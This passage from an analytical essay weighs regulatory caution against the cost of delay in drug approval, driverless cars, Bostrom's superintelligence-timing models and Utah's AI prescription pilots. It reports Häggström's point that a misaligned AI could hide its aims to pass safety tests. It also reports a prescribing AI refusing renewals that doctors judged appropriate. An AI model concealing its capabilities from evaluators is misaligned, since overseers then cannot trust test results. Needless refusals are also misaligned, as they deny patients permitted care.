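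An earlier version of *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) scores a disease's severity from 0 to 1 by adding its deaths to the years people live with disability from it, then dividing by the number who have the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71, prostate cancer 0.05, and the side effects of medical treatment in general 0.07.

The formula for the pass mark starts halfway between the average result for a useless drug and the average result for an effective one. It then lowers the mark by the logarithm of the ratio of the disease's severity to the side effects' severity, divided by the distance between the two averages, so the mark falls when the disease is worse than the side effects and rises when it is milder. For pancreatic cancer, the best policy lets 27.9 percent of useless drugs through, more than ten times the usual share.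 For prostate cancer, it lets through 1.2 percent, about half the usual share. The 2019 version gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

Suppose that 50 of 100 candidate drugs for pancreatic cancer work, and that each is tested in a trial of the model's optimal size, with 1,027 patients on the drug and 1,027 in the comparison group. The usual threshold would pass about 40 of the good drugs and one useless one. The looser threshold would pass 49 good drugs and 14 useless ones, which is nine more that work and 13 more that don't. In the model, this is a net benefit because missing a good drug does ten times as much harm as approving a useless one.

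Severity depends on the treatments people already have. In the 2010 data that Montazerhodjat and Lo used, HIV's severity score was only 0.10, and the best threshold was 2.8 percent, close to the usual one. With the drugs available in 1988, the score would have been much higher, which supports the AIDS protesters' argument.

The results depend heavily on the share of candidate drugs that work, which the researchers assumed was half. If the share were 60 percent, the threshold for pancreatic cancer would rise to 51.2 percent, so just over half of useless drugs would pass. If it were 20 percent, the same formula with the same trial size would give a threshold of about 14 percent. The side-effect score is an average for all of medicine, and many cancer drugs are more toxic than that. The model also leaves out money and the way approval can make the next trial harder to run.

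The model also doesn't support approving drugs on weak evidence. It assumes that the trial measures something patients care about, and its pancreatic cancer trial is nearly as large as a conventional one. Sarepta's main study of eteplirsen had 12 boys and measured a protein. A regulator could accept the argument for a looser approval threshold and still reject that study.

The FDA has moved a little in this direction with draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which start from a stated probability that a drug works and revise it as results come in. But *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that the first design approach in the guidance still fixes the rate of false approvals.

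### Cars that are only slightly safer than drivers

In 2016 Mark Rosekind, then head of NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, said 35,200 people had died on American roads the year before, and asked how many more would die while the country waited for perfect driverless cars. Two researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, published an answer in 2017, which RAND describes in *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*.

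RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compares three policies that would let companies sell driverless cars to the public once the cars were 10, 75 or 90 percent safer than the average American driver. The researchers ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions about when the cars arrive, how quickly people adopt them and how quickly the cars improve.

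Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that the permissive policy saved more lives over 15 years in nearly all conditions. Over 30 years it saved more lives in every combination the researchers tried, sometimes hundreds of thousands more. In the worst cases, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

The 10 percent safety improvement itself accounts for very few of those lives. If cars that were 10 percent safer drove a tenth of all miles, they would prevent 1 percent of road deaths, or about 350 a year by Rosekind's figure. Cars that were 90 percent safer and drove every mile would prevent about 31,700 a year, so reaching that point five years earlier would save nearly 160,000 people. The model's large numbers therefore depend on early cars speeding up the arrival of much safer ones.

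There are good reasons to expect driverless cars to improve faster once they are in public use. They meet rare situations that engineers haven't thought of, a software update can improve the whole fleet overnight, and fares pay for the work. But companies can also learn by testing cars with a trained person ready to take the wheel. If they learn nearly as fast that way, waiting does much less harm than RAND's figures suggest.

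It would also be very hard to tell that a car had reached the 10 percent mark. Human drivers are involved in roughly 1.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 20 billion miles before anyone could confidently detect so small a difference in deaths. A regulator would have to rely on minor crashes as a proxy. Officials haven't yet faced a decision this close, because Waymo's cars have outperformed human drivers on serious crashes by much more than 10 percent.

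A count of deaths also leaves out how the public may react to a machine's mistakes. If an early crash sets the technology back for years, as the San Francisco accident set back Cruise, cautious deployment could save more lives in the long run. A supporter of RAND's position would reply that the public should learn to compare the cars with human drivers, who kill people every day.

### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

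The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to persuade people that superintelligence could destroy humanity. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building it to risky surgery for a heart disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that shares human goals could cure disease and reverse ageing.

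His simplest model compares the average remaining life expectancy of people now alive with and without an immediate launch of superintelligence. Without it, he assumes, they have 40 years left. If they survive the launch, he assumes they would die at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07 percent a year, and live another 1,400 years on average. Launching raises life expectancy if the chance of survival multiplied by 1,400 is more than 40. A 3 percent chance of survival gives 42 years, so in this model launching raises life expectancy even if it has a 97 percent chance of killing everyone.

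A risk that high can count as acceptable because the possible benefit is 35 times larger than what people stand to lose. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33 percent. But doubt about whether the cures would come makes little difference while the 1,400 years remain possible. If a safe superintelligence had only a one-in-ten chance of reversing ageing and otherwise left lifespans alone, the launch would still count as acceptable at any risk below 77 percent. Discounting a claimed benefit usually reduces it to a size that a regulator can weigh against the harm, as in the invented example of 1,000 units that became 60. Here, even a severe discount leaves the benefit far larger than anything else in the calculation, so the conclusion depends on one very speculative number.

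Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them at once. When Bostrom counts later years for less than earlier ones to reflect this, the case for an immediate launch weakens. He also lets the risk fall as researchers make the technology safer. In this version, people should wait as long as the risk removed by another year of work outweighs the deaths that a successful launch would have prevented in that year.

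For example, suppose the risk that a launch kills everyone starts at 50 percent and falls by a twentieth of its value each year. The first year of waiting lowers the risk by 2.5 percentage points. In the model 2.5 percent of people die during that year, but half of them would have died in a failed launch anyway, so waiting adds only about 1.25 points of expected deaths and is the better choice. After almost nine years the benefit and harm of waiting another year are equal, and the model favours launching with a 32 percent chance that everyone dies.

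The model probably overstates the harm of short delays. Its death rate of 2.5 percent a year would mean about 200 million deaths a year worldwide, while the actual number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. Bostrom chose the higher rate because it gives an average of 40 more years of life, but most people alive today are fairly young, and their deaths will come later. If the model started from today's actual death rate, its optimal launch date would be later.

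### A short pause near the end

Bostrom's more detailed models separate the years before anyone can build such a system from the time when a company has one and could release it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then test the real system and use it in their work. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. In many of his scenarios the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build the system quickly and then delay its release for between a few months and a few years.

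He prefers a pause in which the leading company uses up some of its head start. Such a pause needs no new government powers and ends by itself when a rival catches up. He worries that a wider pause could push development to less careful countries, or into the military if governments exempt national security. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving, so that AI leaps ahead when the pause ends. A temporary halt could become permanent, and then the benefits would never arrive. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

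The people said to benefit from this argument are the old, the sick and the poor. Bostrom reasons that an 85-year-old may not live to see a safer AI launch in twenty years, whereas a healthy young person can wait, and that someone whose life is miserable has less to lose. If society gives extra weight to people who are worse off, the best launch date moves earlier. He admits that these people may say they prefer a different date, partly because an old woman, for example, may care more about her grandchildren's prospects than her own.

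### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, a response to Bostrom's paper, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström first objects that the paper counts only the interests of people now alive. Bostrom's earlier work did much to make philosophers take future generations seriously, but here he says plainly that he is leaving them for later work. Häggström answers that a writer is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, especially if the risk is close.

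Häggström also doubts that people want the deal. He thinks the average person would accept less than a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. An advocate of early launch could say that such people misjudge their own interests, but Häggström calls that extreme paternalism. He asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, since requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, and complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent.

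An online commenter found a different problem in a footnote where Bostrom says the risk can also stand for the share of people expected to die at launch. On that reading, the simplest model also favours a plan that would certainly kill 97 percent of humanity so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. The commenter expected nearly everyone to find this horrible. Yet a 97 percent chance of killing everybody seems even worse, because the survivors of the first plan could at least have children and carry on.

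Bostrom replied that the simple model shows when a launch raises life expectancy and was never meant to show what risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology advance. He also said the plan would leave some people dead and others with enormously long lives, which people who care about equality would object to.

Bostrom's first point is fair, though the commenter noted that the later models can also favour launching at high risk, including the 32 percent above. His second point helps him less, because a company that switches on a system it believes has a one-in-three chance of killing everyone is imposing that risk on them, whether or not we call it technological progress. His strongest answer is his original one, that declining to launch also has victims, and the people who would die of cancer while the world waits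 haven't consented to the wait.

### The 2026 dispute over pacing

AI companies usually cite benefits to argue against restrictions, but in 2026 some of the people who expect the largest benefits asked for a slower pace. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. The same month, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

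In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, joined them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He knows the harm delay can do, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still concludes that companies must slow down so that work on the risks can keep up. In *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, Parekh (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had agreed by that evening, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea two days earlier.

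Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, opposes a full pause partly because of AI's benefits. He adds that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first and that he believes companies can build AI safely. He proposed a law requiring a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop the next one, and said that Anthropic would try a 14-day wait. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, found it frustrating that Amodei opens such essays with AI's great potential. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts rather than argues that things will go well if everyone does their job.

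Other critics said the wait was far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the companies to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In his view, Amodei was offering to slow to 85, but the driver needs to stop.

Anthropic had also put off pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reposts Amodei's explanation. The delay lasts at least six weeks, from November to January, and gives the company time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

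### What a six-week delay costs

About 170,000 people die each day, or about 7.1 million in six weeks. A critic of Anthropic's decision to delay one training run by six weeks would be wrong to blame it for all of those deaths, because AI would not have prevented all of them and the delay doesn't put off every cure by six weeks.

Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, as does everybody else's. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks that is slightly too low. Waiting periods cause longer delays because they apply to every new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence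 by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. During each wait, researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest.

Suppose that medical benefits are delayed by as many days as these capabilities, and that AI will eventually prevent half of all deaths, or 85,000 a day. Cures would spread gradually, but each day the whole process is delayed would still lead to 85,000 more deaths in total. The delay is meant to reduce the risk of human extinction, and the table's last column shows how much it would have to reduce that risk to save, on average, as many of the 8.2 billion people now alive as would die because of the delay.

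| Delay to AI's benefits | Deaths AI would have prevented | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 days (Anthropic's six-week training delay) | 212,500 | 1 in 39,000 |
| 37 days (14-day waits) | 3.1 million | 1 in 2,600 |
| 126 days (60-day waits) | 10.7 million | 1 in 770 |
| 10 years (an invented long pause) | 310 million | 1 in 26 |

The 212,500 deaths in the first row would be a terrible loss, but even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would justify them. Justifying the full 7.1 million would take a reduction of only about one in 1,150. Nobody can measure whether six weeks of work on security and alignment achieves that, but people who put the total risk at several percent should find it easy to believe. A shorter effective delay may also improve safety less, although Anthropic still gets six weeks to improve security before that particular model exists,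 even if the delay barely changes the date of superintelligence.

The two sides disagree most about the ten-year row. A cut of one in 26 is nearly 4 percentage points, so someone who thinks ten years of work would lower the risk from 20 percent to 5 should want the pause, while someone who thinks it would lower the risk from 2 percent to 1 should oppose it. Lifland and his colleagues expect that making the risk very small will take many years, more time than they think the United States could take without an agreement with China.

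These figures leave out people not yet born, and counting them would make extinction much worse. They also count a death at 90 the same as a death at 9. The assumption that AI will prevent half of all deaths is generous for the next few decades. Bostrom himself notes that new medicines have to go through long trials and then reach people around the world. If laboratories and hospitals limit how fast cures arrive, delaying AI research by a few days may postpone very few of them.

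### Whether a mistake can be undone

The FDA can withdraw a drug, and a car company can recall its software. Neither step can undo deaths, but both can prevent further harm. The power to reverse a decision is much less useful if officials are slow to use it, as with Makena, which stayed in use for 12 years. RAND's calculation also relies on this power, since a regulator can accept a car that drives only slightly better than a person partly because it can later take that car off the road.

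Nobody could reverse human extinction. Bostrom's side can reply that death is also irreversible for the person who dies, and that millions of people die every month. A pause might be hard to undo as well, if governments build a system to enforce it and never dismantle it. His critics can answer that a society survives the deaths of its members and can learn from them, whereas after extinction nobody is left to decide differently. A long pause would still leave people who can argue for ending it.

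Amodei objects to treating the risk as a fixed probability. He thinks it depends on how carefully companies build and test the systems, so a delay is only as useful as the work done during it. He also thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland disagrees that domestic measures alone would be enough.

### Who carries the risk

A patient who takes a risky drug is also the person it might save. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that the FDA ask a panel of patient representatives how bad it would be for them if the agency approved an ineffective drug or rejected an effective one. The FDA would still make the final decision, but dying people would have some say in an approval threshold that officials now set for everybody. The panel couldn't consent for patients who assume that an approved drug works, and it would have to include some who prefer caution.

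If driverless cars crash less than human drivers, they make streets safer even for pedestrians who will never ride in one. Those pedestrians never agreed to share the street with driverless cars, or with drunk drivers. This is the best answer in any of the three fields to the objection that people haven't consented to the risk, because those who bear it also benefit. It can fail for particular groups, such as wheelchair users, because a lower average risk can hide a higher risk to them.

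Everyone would face the danger from superintelligence, and nobody could opt out. Supporters of an early launch can say that everyone also stands to gain, especially the sick and the old. That is a reason for those people to want an early launch, but nobody has shown that they do. Häggström's demand for majority consent would at least require asking them. His critics could fairly ask why the status quo, in which people go on dying, should continue whenever a vote fails.

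### Whether using a product shows if it is safe

The drug model assumes that a proper trial provides evidence before approval. Selling a drug early can make later evidence scarcer, unless the company is already enrolling patients in the confirmatory trial, as Amylyx was.

Driverless cars produce evidence with every mile, and each mistake harms a few people at most, so they are the best case for learning through use, provided the company has to report its crashes and someone can take the fleet off the road. Companies can learn the same things more safely with a trained driver on board, which is the best reply to RAND's argument. But this costs more, and frequent interventions by the driver make it harder to see what the car would have done alone.

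Researchers also learn a lot from weaker AI systems. In one version of Bostrom's model, researchers test the system each time they have cut its risk by a fifth. The chance that it fails a test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe, and the best policy is to launch after enough passes and hold back after failures. Such tests can identify very dangerous systems but can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. Bostrom adds that the tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

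They also assume that a dangerous system will behave dangerously when researchers test it. Häggström points out that a misaligned superintelligence might understand its situation well enough to hide its aims and abilities, which a tumour or a faulty brake cannot do. Bostrom can reply that researchers will learn more about such deception by studying a real system under close control than from years of theory, which is why he wants the pause to come late. But if the most dangerous systems are also the best able to pass the tests, the company learns very little from a run of good results about whether to launch.

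## AI that prescribes drugs: exemptions granted for patients' sake

An AI program that renews blood-pressure prescriptions is a much easier case for learning through use than superintelligence, because a mistake harms one patient at a time and doctors can check its decisions. Utah has been trying one since January 2026. Its maker, Doctronic, said the program would spare patients missed doses, doctors' fees and long waits, and the state waived some of its medical rules for the trial. The results published so far cover how often the program agrees with doctors, but not whether patients are better off.

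### What Utah waived, and for how long

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* is the signed contract, despite its title. State officials and Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, signed the 12-month agreement on October 23 and 24, 2025. The state announced the service on January 6, 2026, more than two months into the term.

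Normally only a licensed professional may authorise a prescription renewal in Utah. The state's licensing division promised not to act against Doctronic for letting software do it. It also excused the software from parts of the telehealth rules, including the duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient.

Each renewal still goes out under a doctor's name. The division agreed not to discipline that doctor merely for relying on the software, as long as the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. This is hard to reconcile with the office's public assurance, in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, that the licensing standards for responsible clinicians are "untouched". However, patients can still sue, and privacy and federal law still apply. The office can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

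The original list had about 190 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, as well as birth control pills and vitamins. It left out controlled substances and injections but included blood thinners and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause fatal rhythms.

To renew a drug, a patient proves her identity online and photographs the label or bottle. The software looks up her latest prescription in a national database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent changes in her health and whether the drug is working. It either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a patient on a new drug or change a dose.

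The agreement reduced doctors' involvement in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |

The office later tightened the first threshold. The software must now complete 250 prescriptions within a group of drugs before that group can move to Phase 2, and the office must approve the move. Under the old wording, 250 patients renewing mostly cholesterol pills could have moved blood thinners to Phase 2 as well. It is still somewhat unclear how many renewals are reviewed in Phase 2. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a check of 10 percent of cases, which would mean about 100 reviews for every 1,000 renewals instead of 1,000.

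### What the company and the state promised

The Utah Department of Commerce said in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) that the partnership aimed to show that well-regulated AI could help people keep taking their medicine, prevent avoidable hospital visits and reduce spending. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz put the avoidable medical cost of missed medication at more than $100 billion a year nationally. In its proposal, the company stressed rural patients, noting that all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least some areas.

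The most specific benefit is the lower price. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, Doctronic charges $4 per renewal and $39 for a video visit with one of its doctors. Someone who renews one drug every 90 days would save about $140 a year by using the software instead of video visits.

The health claim should be discounted more heavily. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that missed medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30 percent of the problem comes from the difficulty of getting a prescription. That would be 37,500 deaths, or around 375 in Utah, which has about 1 percent of the country's population. But Pavelle's 30 percent includes people who can't afford their medicine, and a quicker renewal doesn't help them. The 125,000 figure is also based on an association between missed medication and death.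 People who stop taking their pills are often sicker or poorer in other ways, so some would have died anyway. Saving even a few dozen Utahns a year would be well worth $4 a renewal, but nobody has shown that the service saves any.

Utah's rules were also only part of the obstacle. The state already lets a pharmacist give a patient an emergency refill of most drugs without a prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the amount last dispensed. Doctors can also write year-long prescriptions without any exemption, and Doctronic's own proposal cited an American Medical Association article on how doing so can save a doctor two hours a day.

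Some people do fall through these gaps, such as a woman who has moved to a new town, has no doctor there and has already used her emergency refill. The state cites an estimate that 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The software only renews prescriptions, so it can help people who already have one, but not a rural patient whose high blood pressure nobody has diagnosed.

### What 99.2 percent agreement measures

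Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care video appointments, in which it compared its software's conclusions with those of the treating doctors. The treatment plans matched in 99.2 percent of cases and the leading diagnosis in 81 percent.

The difference between those two figures suggests that matching treatment plans was a fairly easy test. The software and the doctor disagreed about the most likely diagnosis in about 95 cases, yet nearly always recommended compatible treatment. That can happen because many urgent-care complaints lead to the same advice, such as resting and coming back if symptoms get worse. Where the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers preferred the software's work in 36 percent of cases, a respectable share but a minority.

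Renewing a long-term drug is a different task from urgent care, where a patient describes a new problem. A patient renewing a prescription may feel well while the drug damages her kidneys, or may not know that a hospital doctor meant her to stop taking it. A good decision depends on laboratory results and events since the last visit, and a study of sore throats and rashes wouldn't test whether the software detects when that information is missing.

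Agreement with doctors doesn't measure patients' health either. If doctors renew some prescriptions out of habit, software that copies them perfectly will repeat their mistakes. The study also didn't follow patients to see whether they took more of their medicine or stayed out of hospital. Two of its authors, Pavelle and Oskowitz, founded Doctronic. In July The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the study was still the only publication about the technology, that nobody independent had reviewed it, and that Doctronic planned to publish peer-reviewed studies later in the year.

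### The first five months

In May the state published results from the pilot, all from Phase 1, when a doctor checked each renewal before it reached the pharmacy. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare report them as percentages with different denominators, so it helps to restate them per 100 requests.

| What the AI did | Requests out of 100 | What the first reviewing doctor thought |
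|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | 72 | Agreed in about 66, wanted more information in about 6 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | 28 | Agreed in about 19, thought the AI overcautious in about 9 |

The 91 percent agreement in the headlines is the 66 out of 72. The state also gave a figure of 97 percent, which counts every renewal that either the first doctor or a second doctor considered appropriate. The second doctor reviewed only cases where the first wanted more information, so the extra review could raise the score but never lower it. A fairer test would also have sent a sample of approved renewals to a second doctor. Even at 97 percent, if the software renewed 10,000 prescriptions without advance checks, two doctors in a row would have wanted more information on about 300 of them.

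In its *Healthcare AI* slides for the medical board, the state said that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. That is a reasonable standard, because doctors differ on renewals. But the reviewers in the May results worked for Doctronic. The state has since begun an independent evaluation, which should be more useful.

Fierce Healthcare cautions that the sample was small, which limits what the safety record can show. In the spring, the office said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic's own analyses rated the disagreements between the software and doctors as no more than a "minor-to-moderate" risk. If doctors had approved 250 renewals and none had led to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1.2 percent, or 240 patients in 20,000. Doctronic's founders expected tens of thousands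 of Utahns to use the service in its first year, according to Fortune (2026). Because doctors were checking every renewal, a clean record mostly reflects how well the software and a doctor work together and is much weaker evidence about the software alone.

The overcautious cases also need watching. They cause no harm now beyond the delay, but Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. A tuned version would need its own test, because the 91 percent figure applies only to the cautious version. The office said it welcomed overcaution in a new system and wasn't in a hurry to reduce it.

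### Benefits left for later

When the state launched the pilot, it said it was tracking whether patients got refills on time and kept taking their medicine, as well as access to care, patient satisfaction and cost. In the spring, it wrote on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that it and the company had agreed to measure safety first and add economic and health outcomes later. It said it did not yet have "robust evidence on benefits", only anecdotes that people liked being able to use the service at any hour and in several languages, and that some pharmacists found it convenient.

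Checking safety first is sensible, because speed doesn't justify a service that harms patients. But the agreement gave Doctronic only a year, and about seven months after the launch the pilot was still in Phase 1. In that phase a doctor, and sometimes two, still reviewed every request, so the main claimed saving for doctors could not appear. The early data therefore couldn't test the benefits that had justified the exemption.

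The agreement is also weak on this point. It requires monthly counts of accepted and refused requests and rates of agreement with doctors. Later phases add patient satisfaction and the time from request to pharmacy. It sets no benchmark for missed doses, hospital visits or spending, although the office can ask for more data. The company could therefore meet every benchmark without anyone learning whether patients took their pills more regularly.

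The original term ended in October 2026. The office can extend a pilot but says this one will not renew automatically. If it extends this one without data on health, it will be relying on the same promise as in 2025.

### The medical board asks for a suspension

In a letter dated April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) strongly recommended that the state suspend the program immediately. The board, a panel of doctors and physician assistants, advises the state on medical licensing, and 11 of its 14 members signed the letter. The signers wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. They argued that every refill requires a clinical judgment about doses, side effects and new drug interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without that judgment can stay on the wrong treatment for years.

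The state's licensing and AI directors refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), they pointed out that a licensed doctor was approving every renewal and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, prompting many changes. They also suggested that the members had sidestepped the open-meetings law by writing outside a public meeting.

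The reply is convincing about Phase 1, because suspending the pilot then would have stopped a service in which a doctor looked at each case, probably more carefully than many busy clinics do. It is less convincing about what comes afterwards, which most critics feared. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objected in May that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous". In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

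The board also had a fair complaint that officials had asked doctors for advice before deciding but had not asked the board itself, the public body whose job is to advise them on medical licensing. Officials have since set up a working group with the board and now show it new proposals before approving them. The doctors on the board may have an interest in keeping renewals for doctors, as taxi drivers do in keeping out driverless cars, but their point about missing medical history doesn't depend on that interest.

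### How much of a patient's record the software should see

Doctronic's software has access to records of which prescriptions pharmacies have filled, but usually not to laboratory results, notes from other doctors or hospital discharge papers. In a memorandum dated May 6, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered three options. It could require Doctronic to obtain the patient's record or hold a free video visit before any AI renewal. It could require Doctronic only to recommend one of these steps and record the reason if a patient declined. Or it could leave the rules unchanged.

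The office recommended the middle option. Its best argument was the comparison Lobel asks regulators to make, between the software and the care patients actually get. Covering doctors often approve refills with little individual review, telehealth companies renew drugs for people they have never met, and pharmacists dispense emergency refills using only their own records. A strict requirement would hold the software to a standard that these services don't meet, and it would shut out patients with no regular doctor, who may need the software most.

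The office admitted that the comparison isn't perfect. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember her. The office also acknowledged that missing information matters most for long-term drugs, the kind Doctronic renews.

Another of the office's arguments is weaker. It wrote that a full record would add little safety because the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list included the diabetes drug metformin and the thyroid drug levothyroxine, and earlier in the same memorandum the office had given kidney tests for people taking metformin, and thyroid tests, as examples of what a full record would reveal. It then proposed requiring current laboratory results on file for patients on three blood thinners, and a blood test within 30 days of the first refill for those taking the diuretic chlorthalidone. These protections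 are sensible, and they suggest that the record matters a good deal for some drugs on the list.

The memorandum also dealt with Doctronic's terms of service, which told users that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped most claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Yet Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic had bought malpractice insurance that held the software to a doctor's standard. A patient who read the terms after an injury might have given up on a valid claim. The office asked the company to delete the malpractice sentence and lift the cap for renewals, and has since told the medical board about changes to clarify liability. The office also took flecainide and the headache drug butalbital off the list.

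Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health law, criticised the contract in March for being unclear about who is responsible for injuries. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) she also warned of scope creep, in which a company gets a product accepted and then expands it with less scrutiny than it faced at the start. The state now lists Mello among its healthcare AI advisers. Most of the improvements in this pilot followed objections from people outside the agreement, which is some evidence that publishing the contract was worthwhile.

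### Nolla and the first new prescriptions

Utah then let software start treatment. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a one-year pilot, ending on October 5, 2027, in which an app from Nolla Health prescribes acne creams and gels to adults without an office visit. The app uses photographs of the patient's face and answers to set questions, and it can choose only from treatments approved in advance. It can't prescribe pills, and it must turn away people with severe acne and anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding.

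As with Doctronic, doctors gradually review less of the app's work. For the first 100 patients, they approve each prescription before the patient gets it. For the next 500, the app prescribes on its own and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, doctors check a sample every week. The office describes a stricter version on its website, in which two doctors approve each early prescription. In that version, the app can advance only if doctors agree with at least 95 percent of its decisions and it has never missed a case it should have refused. A serious injury would return the app to full review by doctors.

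Nolla says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96 percent of its recommendations in real cases, which would narrowly meet the 95 percent threshold. Agreement is easier when the app chooses from only a few mild treatments. The rule about missed refusals is the better safeguard, because prescribing tretinoin to a pregnant woman is a worse mistake than choosing the second-best cream.

Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, said that AI will matter most when it gives people care they would otherwise not receive, and the company cites a figure that one in three Americans live in a health-care desert. This overstates the case for an acne app, because Americans can already buy adapalene, a gel related to tretinoin, without a prescription, and several telehealth companies treat acne. The pilot also excludes anyone under 18, although acne is most common in teenagers. The benefit is probably modest,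 consisting of convenience and perhaps lower cost, but the added risk is also small, so the benefit is enough to justify the pilot if the safeguards work.

Officials would learn little from success with acne about whether software should prescribe blood thinners, but that success could easily be cited as proof that AI prescribing is safe. Doctronic's founders have said they hope to move on to new prescriptions such as antibiotics, and Pavelle wants to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss. Utah already has a second renewal pilot, for psychiatric drugs, and has approved another from August AI. The state has asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. Doctronic has also talked to regulators in Arizona, and the law firm Hooper Lundy expects similar disputes there and in Delaware and Texas, which also run sandboxes.

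### The FDA's own pilot

Utah can waive only its own rules. The law professor Sara Gerke asked in the ASCO article whether Nolla's app is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission, and whether federal law lets software prescribe. In July, Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene in Utah. A company can therefore face unresolved federal questions with little prospect of enforcement. An agency's inaction is a weaker form of relief than an exemption, because it comes with no conditions and the agency can change its mind.

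In December 2025 the FDA also announced a formal version, a pilot called TEMPO for digital devices that help people manage chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, back pain and depression. It planned to choose about ten manufacturers for each of four groups of conditions. The chosen companies can supply devices without the usual authorisation while they collect data on how well the devices work.

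TEMPO is more interesting than Utah's pilots because it is linked to payment. The companies take part alongside a Medicare programme in which health providers earn their full fee only if enough of their patients reach set goals, such as lower blood pressure. This gives Medicare a reason to measure the benefit from the start. Many of the goals are still surrogate measures, and providers may prefer patients who are likely to improve anyway. Even so, a similar agreement in Utah would have paid Doctronic more if its patients missed fewer doses.

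### A federal sandbox with a benefit test

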